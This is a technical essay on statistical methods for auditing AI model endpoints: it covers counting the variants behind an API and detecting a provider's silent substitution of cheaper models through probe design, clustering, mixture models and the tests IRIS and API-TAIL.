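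An auditor of text could also learn useful features from known models, although they might not work as well on unknown ones. *FAID* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written text, compared seven text encoders, and the best was 91.9% accurate on known generators and 86.8% on unseen ones. Recognising that a source is new can be even harder. Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of their models from their gateway audit and tested whether it could recognise them as unknown from eight answers. When set to accept 95% of the known models' samples, the audit rejected 26% of the unknown ones with a pool of 17 models, but only 11% with a pool of 45. A larger pool makes it more likely that an unknown model resembles a known one.

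### The procedure in outline

1. Choose probes on which different systems are likely to disagree.
2. Collect answers in groups that each probably reached one variant, such as one session, account, region or route, or one short time window.
3. Compute the distance between every two groups.
4. Split each group in half to learn how far apart two samples from one source usually are.
5. Test whether the groups differ more than a single source would explain, and stop if they don't.
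6. Cluster the groups and choose the number of clusters.
7. Use timestamps to separate versions that replaced one another from variants that answered during the same period.
8. Run all the steps on mixtures of known models, and report the count together with the error rates from those runs.

### Choosing probes and forming groups

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) measured how much the choice of probes matters. It asked 94 models 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound". A program then built a set of questions by repeatedly adding the one that most improved identification of the right model. Ten chosen questions, each asked twice, identified the exact model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random questions. Parikh chose the questions on one half of the answers and scored them on the other, then swapped the halves. Only four questions (bird, dessert, landmark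 and reptile) were among the first ten chosen on both halves, so the selected set depends a good deal on chance.

An auditor counting variants should likewise choose the probes using one set of answers and count the variants using another. When an auditor searches many probes for those on which the groups differ, some will differ by chance, and clustering the same answers would count those chance differences as evidence of separate variants.

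Outputs must be grouped because an auditor cannot work out the number of variants from single answers if each request is routed independently. On a gateway, it is usually best to group outputs by route. Parikh fixed each request to one provider on OpenRouter and switched off the automatic fallback to others. A provider may still run several systems, and to separate those the auditor has to group outputs by session, account or short time window. These groupings work only if routing is somewhat persistent, as Anthropic has said its own routing is.

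A longer window puts more answers in each group but is also more likely to mix variants. Suppose two variants are equally common and each group takes three quarters of its answers from one and a quarter from the other. The average difference between the two kinds of group is then half as large as with pure groups, and the squared distance is a quarter as large. If every group is an even mixture, the average difference disappears.

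Each group should contain the same probes, in random order, so that the groups don't cluster by topic. Running several accounts or regions at the same time also helps, because differences between them then can't be due to the time of day.

### How far apart one source's answers are

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, work out how much sampling noise adds to the distance between two samples. They prove that the expected squared distance is

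E[estimated d²] = d² + V₁/R₁ + V₂/R₂

Here d is the true distance between the two systems. R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of answers per prompt in the two samples, and V₁ and V₂ measure how much each system's answers vary. If there are several prompts, the auditor averages each term over them.

Coin flips show how large the extra terms can be. Suppose one variant says heads 65% of the time, another says heads 35% of the time, and the distance is the difference in the share of heads. The true squared distance is 0.3² = 0.09, and V is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 for both variants. With 40 answers per group, the extra terms add only 0.011. With five answers per group, they add 0.091, so the squared distance between two groups from the same variant is, on average, about as large as the true squared distance between the two variants.

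An auditor can estimate the noise without a reference model by splitting a group in half and measuring the distance between the halves. Each half contains half as many answers, so the expected squared distance is twice the noise between two full groups, and the auditor should halve it before making comparisons. Bruckner assigned answers alternately to the two halves so that both covered the same period. Comparing the start of a session with its end would also be useful. If they are clearly farther apart than the alternating halves, the group may have changed variant partway through.

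In easy cases, the differences between models are much larger than the variation within each model's outputs. *Trust, but verify* (2025) describes a test that used simple factual questions on models that run on Gaia, a network of independent AI servers. The average distance between two models was 32 to 65 times the scatter within a model, even for two sizes of Gemma.

But split halves share the same settings, so they can't show how far apart two legitimate configurations of the same model lie. Hu and colleagues measured this on 41 models, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 moved a model's answers by 0.975 on average, more than the 0.943 between different models of one family. Lowering it to 0.7 moved them by 0.992, about as far as the 0.988 between models of different families. These values are all close to the maximum, which compresses the differences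 between them. On a measure with no upper limit, the drop to 0.7 gave 3.7, compared with 4.0 between families. That is slightly less than a change of family, but still large enough that one model could be counted as two.

Their remedy is to collect each known model's answers at several settings and match an unknown sample to the nearest set. This identified the right one of 115 models 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best earlier method. Someone counting unknown variants has no such collection, but could run a few open models at several temperatures to see how much temperature alone changes their answers to the chosen probes. *API-TAIL* instead fits one effective temperature to each batch of answers before scoring it, which requires a local copy of the advertised model.

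### Thirty groups of coin flips

Clustering algorithms divide data whether or not there is anything to divide, so the auditor should test for excess variation beforehand. With coin flips, a standard homogeneity test does this:

X² = Σ n(h_g − h)² / (h(1 − h))

where n is the number of answers per group, h_g is the share of heads in group g, h is the share in all the answers together, and the sum runs over the groups. A group with 26 heads in 40 flips, when half of all flips are heads, contributes 40 × 0.15² / 0.25 = 3.6. If one source produced everything, each group would contribute about 1.

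Suppose an auditor has 30 groups, 15 from the variant at 65% heads and 15 from the variant at 35%. If all the groups came from a single source, X² would exceed 42.6 in about 5% of audits, so 42.6 is the cutoff. An auditor who knew there were two variants could also sort the groups by majority, assigning mostly-heads groups to one variant and mostly-tails groups to the other, and breaking ties at random. The table shows how well both methods would do and includes a fourth design for comparison.

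| Groups × answers per group | Groups sorted wrongly | Expected X² | 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 40 | 2.7% | about 135 | 42.6 |
| 30 × 5 | 23.5% | about 40 | 42.6 |
| 30 × 1 | 35% | 30 | 42.6 |
| 240 × 5 | 23.5% | about 326 | 276 |

With 40 answers per group, the test would almost never miss the second variant, and the majority rule would misplace fewer than one group in 30 on average. With five answers per group, the test would miss the variant more often than not, and the rule would misplace about seven groups. With one answer per group, X² equals the number of groups whether or not there is a second variant, unless all the answers are the same, in which case the formula doesn't work.

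The last design uses the same 1,200 answers as the first, but in groups of five. The test would usually detect the second variant, though nearly a quarter of the groups would be sorted wrongly. Many small groups can therefore show that an endpoint has more than one variant without reliably showing which variant produced each group.

Real probes have more than two answers, and an audit uses many probes. The auditor can add up the differences over all probes and find the cutoff by shuffling each probe's answers separately among the groups. Parikh used 1,000 such shuffles to compare each provider's answers with those of other providers of the same model. Parikh also corrected for making many comparisons, since 100 comparisons at the 5% level would yield about five false alarms.

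A large X² is evidence that something varied between groups, but not necessarily that the service uses separate variants. If a single system's chance of heads drifted evenly between 24% and 76% during the audit, the expected X² with 40 answers per group would also be about 135.

Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, give a general method for this problem. They simulate data that have no clusters but share the real data's other regularities, then test whether the real data look more clustered than the simulated data. In one example, patients' methadone doses over 180 days tend to be similar on neighbouring days, so the simulated patients have the same day-to-day dependence. For an endpoint, the auditor could simulate one system that drifts slowly or changes with load. The result depends on the simulation, and Hennig and Lin warn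 that the test will reject the no-cluster hypothesis too readily if another cluster-free model fits the data and tends to produce data that look more clustered than the simulated data.

### Silhouettes, gaps and information criteria

If the test finds excess variation, the auditor clusters the groups. A common method, average linkage, starts with each group as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. The merges form a tree, and the number of clusters depends on where the auditor cuts it.

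Cutting at the distance that 95% of same-source pairs stay below can split one variant's outputs into several clusters. Thirty groups form 435 pairs, so even if one variant produced them all, about 22 pairs would exceed that distance. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem but doesn't give a rule for choosing the number of clusters.

The silhouette is one of the most popular rules for choosing the number of clusters. *Convex clustering via ℓ1 fusion penalization* (2014) defines its two inputs for each item as a, the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b, the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the auditor picks the number of clusters with the highest average score. With Bruckner's median distances, the score would be about 0.70 for different models (a = 0.140, b = 0.463) and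 about 0.38 for two providers of one model (a = 0.140, b = 0.227).

The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, because b is computed from a neighbouring cluster. An auditor who chooses the number of clusters by maximising it will therefore always report at least two variants. The search range can raise this minimum. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered solutions separately for each model and used the silhouette to choose a number of clusters from 5 to 12. That range was reasonable for studying different ways of solving a problem, but an auditor who copied it would find at least five clusters behind every endpoint, including those with one model.

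The gap statistic can return one cluster. *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) sets it out as

Gap(k) = E*[log W_k] − log W_k

W_k is the total spread within clusters when there are k of them. It nearly always falls as k rises, so a small W_k alone is little evidence that k is the right number. E* is the average over reference data with no clusters, such as points scattered evenly over the same range as the real data. The rule is to choose the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap for k + 1 minus one standard error.

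This rule has had mixed results. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) reports that many algorithms combined with it found only one cluster in biological data that contained more, and cites two studies in which it found too many. An even scatter is also a poor reference for an endpoint, because a single model's answers are far from evenly spread. Shuffling answers among groups would give a better reference.

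An information criterion compares how well models with different numbers of clusters explain the data, and charges for each extra parameter. *Significance-Based Categorical Data Clustering* (2022) gives the usual version, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC(k) = −2 log L + D ln N

L is the probability of the data under the best model with k clusters, D is the number of parameters, and N is the number of items. The best k is the one that gives the lowest value. For grouped answers, L is the product of the groups' probabilities. Each group's probability is a weighted average, over the variants, of the probability that the variant would produce all the answers in the group.

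In the coin-flip example, a second variant adds two parameters, its chance of heads and its routing share, which add a penalty of 2 ln 30 ≈ 6.8. With 40 answers per group, the true two-variant model raises 2 log L by about 72 on average compared with a single fair model, so BIC would select two variants. With five answers per group the rise is about 2, so BIC would usually select one, and with one answer per group there is no rise.

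How well BIC performs depends on the cluster shape the model assumes. *Evaluation of the number of clusters in a data set using p-values* (2026) compares several rules on simulated data with one or two bell-shaped clusters, repeating each simulation 100 times. BIC did best of all the rules when the model let the clusters stretch in a common direction, but failed badly when the model required them to be round. The gap statistic's performance was mediocre.

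Methods for choosing the number of clusters in categorical data, such as one-word answers, are also unreliable. The 2022 study adapted the gap statistic to categorical data and tested it on 19 standard datasets. Its most frequent estimate was correct for ten of them.

Hennig and Lin's simulations can improve any of these rules. For example, the auditor can compute the silhouette at each k on both the real data and the cluster-free simulations, then subtract the simulated average from the real value and divide by the simulated standard deviation. The k with the highest calibrated score is where the data are most clustered compared with what a single source would produce. The same simulations also test whether the data are clustered at all, so the auditor can now get an answer of k = 1.

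For one-word answers, I would fit the grouped mixture by likelihood and choose the number of clusters with BIC, starting from one cluster. Distances lose information when groups are small, because one answer per question is little evidence about a distribution. With 40 answers, one to each of 40 questions, Parikh found that likelihood identified the right model 92% of the time and Jensen–Shannon distance only 65%. Long answers have no known simple formula for the likelihood, so a tree with a calibrated silhouette is more practical for them.

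### Why Bayesian mixtures can find extra clusters

A Bayesian mixture starts with a prior probability for every possible grouping and updates it with the data, which gives a probability for each possible number of clusters instead of a single estimate. Under the prior of a Dirichlet process mixture, a popular kind, each new item joins an existing cluster with a probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant α. If α is 1, the expected number of clusters before the data are considered is about 4 for 30 items and 7.5 for 1,000.

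Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, apply a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single bell curve. Even though the model assumes the correct shape and width, the probability it assigns to there being only one cluster goes to zero as the sample grows.

With n items and α = 1, the prior probability that all of them share one cluster is 1/n. The prior probability that one particular item is alone and the rest are together is 1/(n(n − 1)). Any of the n items could be the lone one, so the total probability of such a split is 1/(n − 1). With 100 items, the prior probability is 1% for a single cluster and 1.01% for a split with one lone item. Giving one item its own cluster hardly worsens the fit, so the data never provide strong evidence against it. Miller and Harrison use this alone to show that the probability of one cluster cannot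 settle above about 74%. Including the other ways to split off a few items shows that this probability goes to zero.

Miller and Harrison (2013) show in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that the problem extends well beyond bell curves. Their theorem covers binomial and multinomial data, such as counts of heads or of one-word answers. In their terms, a component is one of the distributions in the mixture, and a cluster is the set of items in the sample that a component produced. In their simulations with four components, typical groupings had four large clusters and a couple of tiny ones. Biologists had used these models to count animal populations, including the subspecies of impala in a sample of 216 antelopes.

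The theorem concerns unlimited data, so it is less clear how much this matters in an ordinary sample. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that the models count too many clusters, but only by a limited amount, which a good method of summarising the results may correct. The theorem also assumes that α is fixed. According to *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022), letting the data inform α can restore the correct count, provided the assumed shape of the components is exactly right.

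Some researchers ignore tiny clusters. This is risky for an endpoint, because if a provider sends a few requests to a cheaper model, their outputs would form a tiny cluster that corresponds to a real variant.

Miller and Harrison recommend placing a prior directly on the number of components. With enough data, this gives the true number if the shape assumed for each component is right. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that the method fails if the shape is even slightly wrong. As the data grow, the probability of any particular count goes to zero, because the model keeps adding components to fit the true shape more closely. Setting a maximum doesn't help much, since the estimate is then typically the maximum. An auditor who allowed up to ten variants could find ten for that reason alone.

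One-word answers are easier to model because the auditor does not have to guess the shape of their distribution. If a variant answers each request independently, its answer counts follow a multinomial distribution exactly. Drift, load and caching would break the independence, and a large enough sample would then probably produce extra clusters. Assuming that embeddings of long answers follow bell curves is convenient but almost certainly wrong. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) notes that several bell curves may have to be merged to describe one irregular cluster.

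There may also be no true number of clusters to find. In *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015), a later paper on the method they recommend, Miller and Harrison call the question meaningless when clusters are purely notional, as they may be for images or documents. They contrast this with recordings of several neurons, where there is a true number to find but the form of each neuron's signal is unclear. An endpoint resembles the neuron example once the auditor has decided which differences between models count.

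### Many tiny clusters or a few large ones

Another reason to be careful with methods from die studies is that cluster sizes grow differently as the sample grows. When a numismatist examines twice as many coins from a large coinage, many of the additional coins will come from new dies, so most clusters will stay small. An auditor who collects twice as many groups from a service with three variants should still find three clusters, each roughly twice as large.

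Miller, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) show in *Microclustering* that ordinary mixture models, including Dirichlet process mixtures, assume each cluster grows in proportion to the data. They define the microclustering property, under which the largest cluster's share of the data approaches zero as the data grow. Their main application is finding duplicate records in databases. One of their test cases has 5,000 records in 4,500 clusters, of which 4,100 contain a single record. *Large-scale entity resolution via microclustering Ewens–Pitman random partitions* (2025) also requires the number of clusters to grow in proportion to the data.

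Natarajan and colleagues used a microclustering prior for Nero's coins because there were so few coins from each die. Under such a prior, an auditor who doubled the number of groups would expect roughly twice as many variants, which makes no sense for a service with a handful of systems. The prior has less influence when each cluster has many items, as Natarajan and colleagues point out, so it would do the most harm in a small audit. A gateway that sends requests to dozens of hosts might be an intermediate case, but it would still have few variants compared with the number of groups an auditor could collect.

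### Using timestamps

A cluster count covers the whole collection period, so it may combine versions that were never in service together. The auditor can check this by listing the groups in chronological order. Suppose the 30 groups fall into two clusters of 15, and every group in one cluster precedes every group in the other. If the variants had answered in random order, this would happen about once in 78 million audits, so the provider almost certainly replaced one version with the other. If the clusters alternate throughout the period, two variants were probably available together.

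Clusters might also alternate regularly because a provider uses one system at busy times and another at night, never both at once. Collecting groups in parallel through several accounts or regions would help to check whether this is happening. If groups collected within the same few minutes fall into different clusters, the variants were in service together.

In Parikh's study, one source's share of the answers changed over time. The reference answers for Mistral Small 3.2 were collected through OpenRouter's default routing, so they could have come from several providers. Parikh modelled them as a mixture of two known sources, the developer's own endpoint and the other providers. The developer's endpoint accounted for an estimated 17% of the answers overall, but 64% of one batch, collected on 30 September. An auditor who looked only at the total would have missed this change.

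### Testing the method on known mixtures

The auditor cannot check the count on a real endpoint, but can test the method on mixtures with a known number of variants. Zhang and colleagues tested their audit this way by mixing answers from pairs of six leading models. For the median pair, about 64 queries were enough to detect a second model that supplied 10% of the answers, though several pairs remained undetectable after 256 queries. The same experimental design can be used to test blind counting, but their results don't carry over to it because their audit had reference samples and tested for dilution.

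Mixtures used to test a count should have the same number of groups, group sizes and probes as the real audit. They should cover one, two, three and more variants, with equal and unequal shares. Some should contain closely related variants, such as one model at two precisions or with two system prompts, because a method that separates models from different companies may merge these. Others should contain one system at different times of day. These single-system tests matter most, since they show how often the method counts a variant that doesn't exist. Even if 100 of them all give a count of one, the true error rate could be about 3%.

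The person running the method should not know the right answers. Parikh sent questions to ten models on another host under random code names and recorded the identifications before reading the key. All ten identifications were right with the full set of questions, and eight were right with the best twenty. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the perfect score runs from 69% to 100%.

These tests produce a table of true counts against estimated counts. It may show, for example, that the method usually gives three when there are three variants but often gives three when there are four. An estimate of three on the real endpoint would then mean "three or four". Such errors can occur even under good conditions, as in the toolmark experiment, where clustering found 49 sources instead of 40.

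Cluster membership is also uncertain. The auditor can repeat the clustering on random subsets of the answers and record how often each pair of groups ends up in the same cluster. The link between two groups is reliable if they share a cluster in 98% of the repetitions, but the auditor should leave them unassigned if the figure is near 50%.

The precision of an estimated routing share depends on the number of groups, and extra answers within a group only help sort it correctly. If 15 of 30 correctly sorted groups belong to one variant, the 95% interval for its share of groups runs from about 31% to 69%, whether each group holds 40 answers or 4,000. A careful report of the coin-flip audit might read: "From 9 a.m. to noon, at least two configurations answered this endpoint. Each handled about 30% to 70% of sessions, and our tests would often have missed a third configuration that behaved like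 one of these."

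## Detecting a variant that answers few requests

In the coin-flip example, two variants each handled about half of the groups. A provider trying to save money discreetly would more likely send a small share of requests to a cheaper model, and 30 groups might include no answers from it.

### How many groups it takes to reach a rare variant

Suppose a variant handles a share w of the groups, and the gateway routes each group independently. The probability that all of G groups miss it is

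(1 − w)ᴳ

With a share of w = 1% and G = 300 groups, the auditor would miss the variant entirely about 4.9% of the time. No clustering method could then find it, because the data would contain none of its outputs. With only 30 groups, the auditor would miss it about 74% of the time, and would miss even a variant with a 9.5% share about 5% of the time.

An auditor needs about 3/w groups for a 95% chance of reaching a variant that handles a share w of groups, which means 30 groups for a 10% share, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, if 300 groups all come from known variants, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that all other variants together handle no more than about 1% of groups.

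Extra answers within a group don't help, and 300 groups of 40 answers require 12,000 answers. A single unusual group is also weak evidence of a variant. For a 95% chance of getting at least two groups from a variant that answers 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 470 groups, or about 630 to get at least three.

### When a noisy group looks like a rare variant

An auditor could apply the numismatists' coverage formula to clusters, counting a cluster that contains only one group as a singleton. However, sorting errors distort the estimate more here than in a die study.

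Suppose three variants share the traffic about equally, and the auditor collects 300 groups. All three variants will appear, so the true coverage is 100%. But if the clustering leaves six noisy groups as singletons, the auditor sees nine clusters instead of three. The estimated coverage is then 1 − 6/300 = 98%, which wrongly implies that unseen variants handle 2% of the traffic. Esty's geometric formula would give a total of (9 + 6)/0.98 ≈ 15 variants.

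More data would make this worse. With 3,000 groups and the same error rate, there would be 60 false singletons, and the estimated total would be about 126. Real rare variants stop being singletons as the sample grows, because more groups arrive from each of them. If the number of singletons keeps growing in proportion to the sample, sorting errors are the likely cause.

Biologists face this problem when they count microbe species from DNA, because a sequencing error can look like a new species that appears only once. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that the rare species in a sample carry nearly all the information about the species the sample missed. Errors that create false rare species therefore distort the most informative counts. A supplement to *Differential richness inference for 16S rRNA marker gene surveys* models how misclassified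 members of real species create false ones and change the estimated number of unseen species.

*A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, a study of insect diversity, uses a correction by Chiu and Chao that ignores the observed number of singletons and estimates the true number from the species that appear two, three or four times. The researchers then removed the surplus singletons at random. The correction needs enough moderately rare species, and the researchers had to adjust it because sparse data could give negative results. An endpoint with three busy variants would probably have no clusters of two to four groups, so the correction would have no data for its estimate. Removing singletons at random could also delete the only group from a real rare variant.

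An auditor can do better by sending more probes through the session that produced the singleton. If the new answers are just as unusual, the singleton probably came from a different system. If they resemble one of the large clusters, the first result was probably noise. This works only if the session still reaches the same system.

### Scoring single answers against a reference

An auditor who has a trusted sample from the advertised model can look for a second source without grouping the answers. The auditor checks whether each answer is typical of that model, and a few very atypical ones may be enough to reveal a substitute. IRIS, the gateway audit by Zhang and colleagues, uses this approach.

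IRIS prompts models for random output, such as a coin flip, a number from 1 to 100, eight random digits, or a string of 16 zeros and ones. The longer strings reveal each model's biases best. The coin flip was the weakest probe, and even 48 flips did not separate the models reliably.

The auditor first collects labelled answers from the advertised model and from a library of possible substitutes, then trains a classifier on features such as how often each symbol appears and how long it repeats. For any answer y, the classifier estimates the probability that the advertised model wrote it, and the score is

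s(y) = −log(estimated probability)

An answer that the classifier assigns to the advertised model with probability 0.9 scores about 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 scores 4.6. The auditor sets a threshold that few answers from the advertised model exceed and calls any answer above it a "tell".

Let α₁ be the fraction of the advertised model's answers that are tells, q the same fraction for the substitute, and ε the substitute's routing share. The expected fraction of tells at the endpoint is

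f = (1 − ε)α₁ + εq

Solving for the routing share gives

ε = (f − α₁) / (q − α₁)

Suppose 5% of honest answers and 65% of the substitute's answers are tells, and the auditor finds 23 tells in 100 answers. The substitute's estimated share of the answers is (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05) = 30%.

If the substitute is not in the library, the auditor doesn't know q and can only put a lower bound on the share. Because q can't exceed 1, the share is at least (0.23 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 19%, apart from sampling error.

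### Why close substitutes cost so much more

The number of requests needed follows from the chance of seeing no tells. Each request reaches the substitute and produces a tell with probability εq, so the probability that m requests produce no tell from the substitute is

(1 − εq)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εqm)

To keep this below a chosen miss probability δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If a substitute answers 10% of requests and half of its answers are tells, keeping the probability of missing it to 5% takes m = 3.0/(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 60 requests. If q = 1 and ε = 1%, the formula gives 300, the same as for groups, because every answer from the substitute is then a tell.

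This budget assumes that a single tell is enough to flag the endpoint. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% over 60 requests, the advertised model can therefore produce a tell at most about once in 1,200 answers. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,600 reference answers with no tells. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold from only 1,000 reference answers, the actual false-alarm rate on the 16-bit probe was 9% to 14%.

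If the models are similar, both produce tells, and the auditor has to detect a small excess. Let p₀ be the honest tell rate. The substitute adds about ε(q − p₀)m tells, while the honest number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(m p₀(1 − p₀)). For a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, the excess must be about 3.3 standard deviations, which gives

m ≈ 10.8 × p₀(1 − p₀) / (ε²(q − p₀)²)

When p₀ = 5%, q = 10% and the variant answers 10% of requests, the auditor needs to send about 20,000 requests. If the variant answers only 5%, the auditor needs about 80,000. In the easy case, the same halving only doubles the number needed, from 60 to 120.

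Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε² for every possible test, unless the substitute gives some answers that would be extraordinarily rare from the advertised model. They present the slower 1/ε growth as a measurement over a limited range of shares, because it would probably not hold at arbitrarily small shares for two models that can produce all the same strings.

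Within that range, the law holds well for clearly different models. For the median pair among 17 models on OpenRouter, separating mixed from honest traffic took about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests at shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. But 256 requests were not enough to detect any share of a Qwen model at temperature 0.9 mixed into the same model at temperature 1. This insensitivity is useful to an auditor who wants to detect only changes of model.

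### What IRIS detects in constructed mixtures

Zhang and colleagues built artificial gateways from real answers by those 17 models, using each as the advertised model and each of the others as the substitute, which gave 272 ordered pairs. They judged 218 of these pairs separable because the substitute produced tells at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than the advertised model did.

Their main test used 80 requests and allowed for a fixed rate of honest tells, so the number of requests it needed grew as 1/ε². For the 218 separable pairs, its false-alarm rate was 0.017 and its average power was 0.85 at a 30% share, 0.30 at 10%, and 0.11 at 5%. The other 54 pairs included close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3, and advertised models whose random strings were not distinctive. Across all 272 pairs, the test reached 95% power at a 30% share for only about half.

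The false-alarm rate was also well above average for some pairs. The median was zero, but the rate exceeded 5% for about 8% of the separable pairs and reached 56% for one. It was highest when a fresh sample of honest answers happened to contain no tells, so the test flagged even a few later ones. A more cautious test lowered the average to 0.65% and the maximum to 39%, but its power at a 30% share dropped to 0.78.

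A separate check used request budgets calculated to give 90% power when a variant answers 30% of requests. The budgets averaged 112 requests, but actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of pairs reached the 90% target. Each pair had only about 33 answers for setting its thresholds, so an auditor should treat the calculated budget as a minimum.

Removing the substitute from the library reduced detection power only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.78 at a 30% share. The average lower bound on the share was 20%.

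Persistent routing makes grouping possible but weakens this kind of test. In one simulation with 80 requests and a substitute that answered 30% of them, power fell from 1.00 with independent routing to 0.77 when requests went to the same model in runs of about 16 on average. Runs of that length reduce 80 requests to about five routing decisions, and five independent decisions would all miss the substitute 17% of the time. The estimated share remained correct on average, but nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 35% of the time. An auditor should therefore spread the requests over many sessions and calculate the uncertainty from the number of sessions.

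All these shares are measured on the probes, and a gateway could recognise requests for random strings and answer them with the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple filter caught all 13 obvious prompts and three of four reworded ones. Hiding the 16 bits inside a made-up device log defeated a filter that looked for bare strings of digits, and eight such answers were still enough to identify each of five commercial models. A gateway that can detect a prompt's purpose could still evade the audit.

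Other tests show the same dependence on the substitute. *KBF* reports the smallest share of substituted requests that its questions about borderline facts could detect with 95% power. With one round of questions, this share was 34% for Kimi K2 replacing Claude Opus and 75% for GLM-5 replacing Claude Sonnet. A second round lowered these figures to 23% and 55%. For four cheaper substitutes, the smallest detectable share with two rounds ranged from 15% to 34%.

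In *What the Middleman Delivers*, a study of companies that resell access to models, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evaluated a test of 25 difficult questions, each asked five times, on simulated mixtures of answers from known models. The test flagged every mixture in which Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 25% of the answers from either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra's answers, the test flagged none of the mixtures with 10% replaced, 4% of those with 25% replaced, and 78% of those with 50% replaced. Wu and colleagues point out that these figures are probably optimistic, because they had selected the questions using the same substitute-model answers that went into the mixtures.

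### Separating several substitutes

IRIS can also estimate the shares of several substitutes at once. For each answer, the classifier gives a probability for every model in the library, and the average of these probabilities over a model's answers is that model's signature. The endpoint's average probabilities should be a weighted average of the signatures of the models behind it. The auditor estimates the shares by finding the non-negative weights that fit best.

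Suppose the advertised model has the signature (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), substitute A has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and substitute B has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). If the endpoint's average is (0.59, 0.24, 0.17), the only mix that gives exactly that average is 70% advertised model, 20% A and 10% B.

If A and B had the same signature, every way of dividing the 30% between them would fit equally well. The auditor could estimate their combined share but could not tell whether there were one or two substitutes. More generally, Zhang and colleagues show that the shares are identifiable only if the differences between the substitutes' signatures and the advertised model's signature are linearly independent. If the differences are linearly dependent, more requests don't help, though a different probe might.

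An unlisted model can cause the opposite error. If model C has the signature (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) but is not in the library, a service where C answers 30% of requests looks exactly like one where A and B answer 15% each, and the auditor counts two substitutes instead of one.

The method estimates shares well when the models are known and distinct. In tests with 200 requests and either two substitutes at 20% each or three at 15% each, the largest error in the estimated shares had a median of 3 to 4 percentage points. The count can still be wrong, because sampling noise can give small positive weights to models that are absent. The auditor therefore needs a rule for deciding which weights to count.

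In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used likelihood for a similar purpose. They recorded how often each of 16 models chose each option in five simple prompts. They then calculated how probable the endpoint's answers would be under each possible combination of substitute model and routing share, and kept the combination that made those answers most probable. In simulations with an even mixture, the typical error in the share was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200.

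This version assumes exactly one substitute, so it can't detect a second. It is also sensitive to harmless settings. Miao and colleagues' separate test for any difference from the reference almost always rejected an unchanged DeepSeek model when they added system prompts asking for direct or lowercase answers.

### Allowing for honest differences in settings

*API-TAIL* (October 2026) tolerates many such settings by using a composite null, and it works with ordinary prompts.

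The auditor's local copy of the advertised model first measures how surprising each token in an answer is. The surprisal of a token is −log of its probability, and the copy also calculates the average surprisal it would expect at that position. In the three-token example from the first section, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the expected surprisal is 0.83. The most likely token has a surprisal of 0.41, which is 0.42 below expectation, while the least likely has 2.41, which is 1.58 above. The score for a whole answer is

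z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

An answer sampled from the copy at the same temperature should score close to zero on average, and rarely above 3.

The next step is temperature alignment. A higher temperature makes all of a provider's answers more surprising, while sending 10% of requests to another model makes only some of them very surprising. The auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which the scores add up to almost zero. This removes most of the shift that affects the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

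To set a threshold for this count, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor simulates honest audits and finds the count that only 5% of them exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 of 200 answers. On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

The table gives the power for selected substitutes. "Short" answers have at most 30 tokens and are generated with fixed settings, while "long" answers have up to 400 tokens and are generated with the provider's default settings.

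| Advertised model and answers | Substitute | 5% share, 200 requests | 10%, 200 | 25%, 200 | 10%, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Previous release, third-party host | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous release, third-party host | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous release, developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
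| Gemma-4-31B, short | Smaller sibling | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Smaller sibling | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the main substitute in each of the four settings, power at a 10% share with 200 requests ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. Small shares are difficult to detect because the number of untypical answers must exceed a threshold. For short Qwen answers the threshold was seven, so the audit needed at least eight untypical answers. At a 5% share, the substitute would write only about ten of the 200 answers, and most of those would have to stand out.

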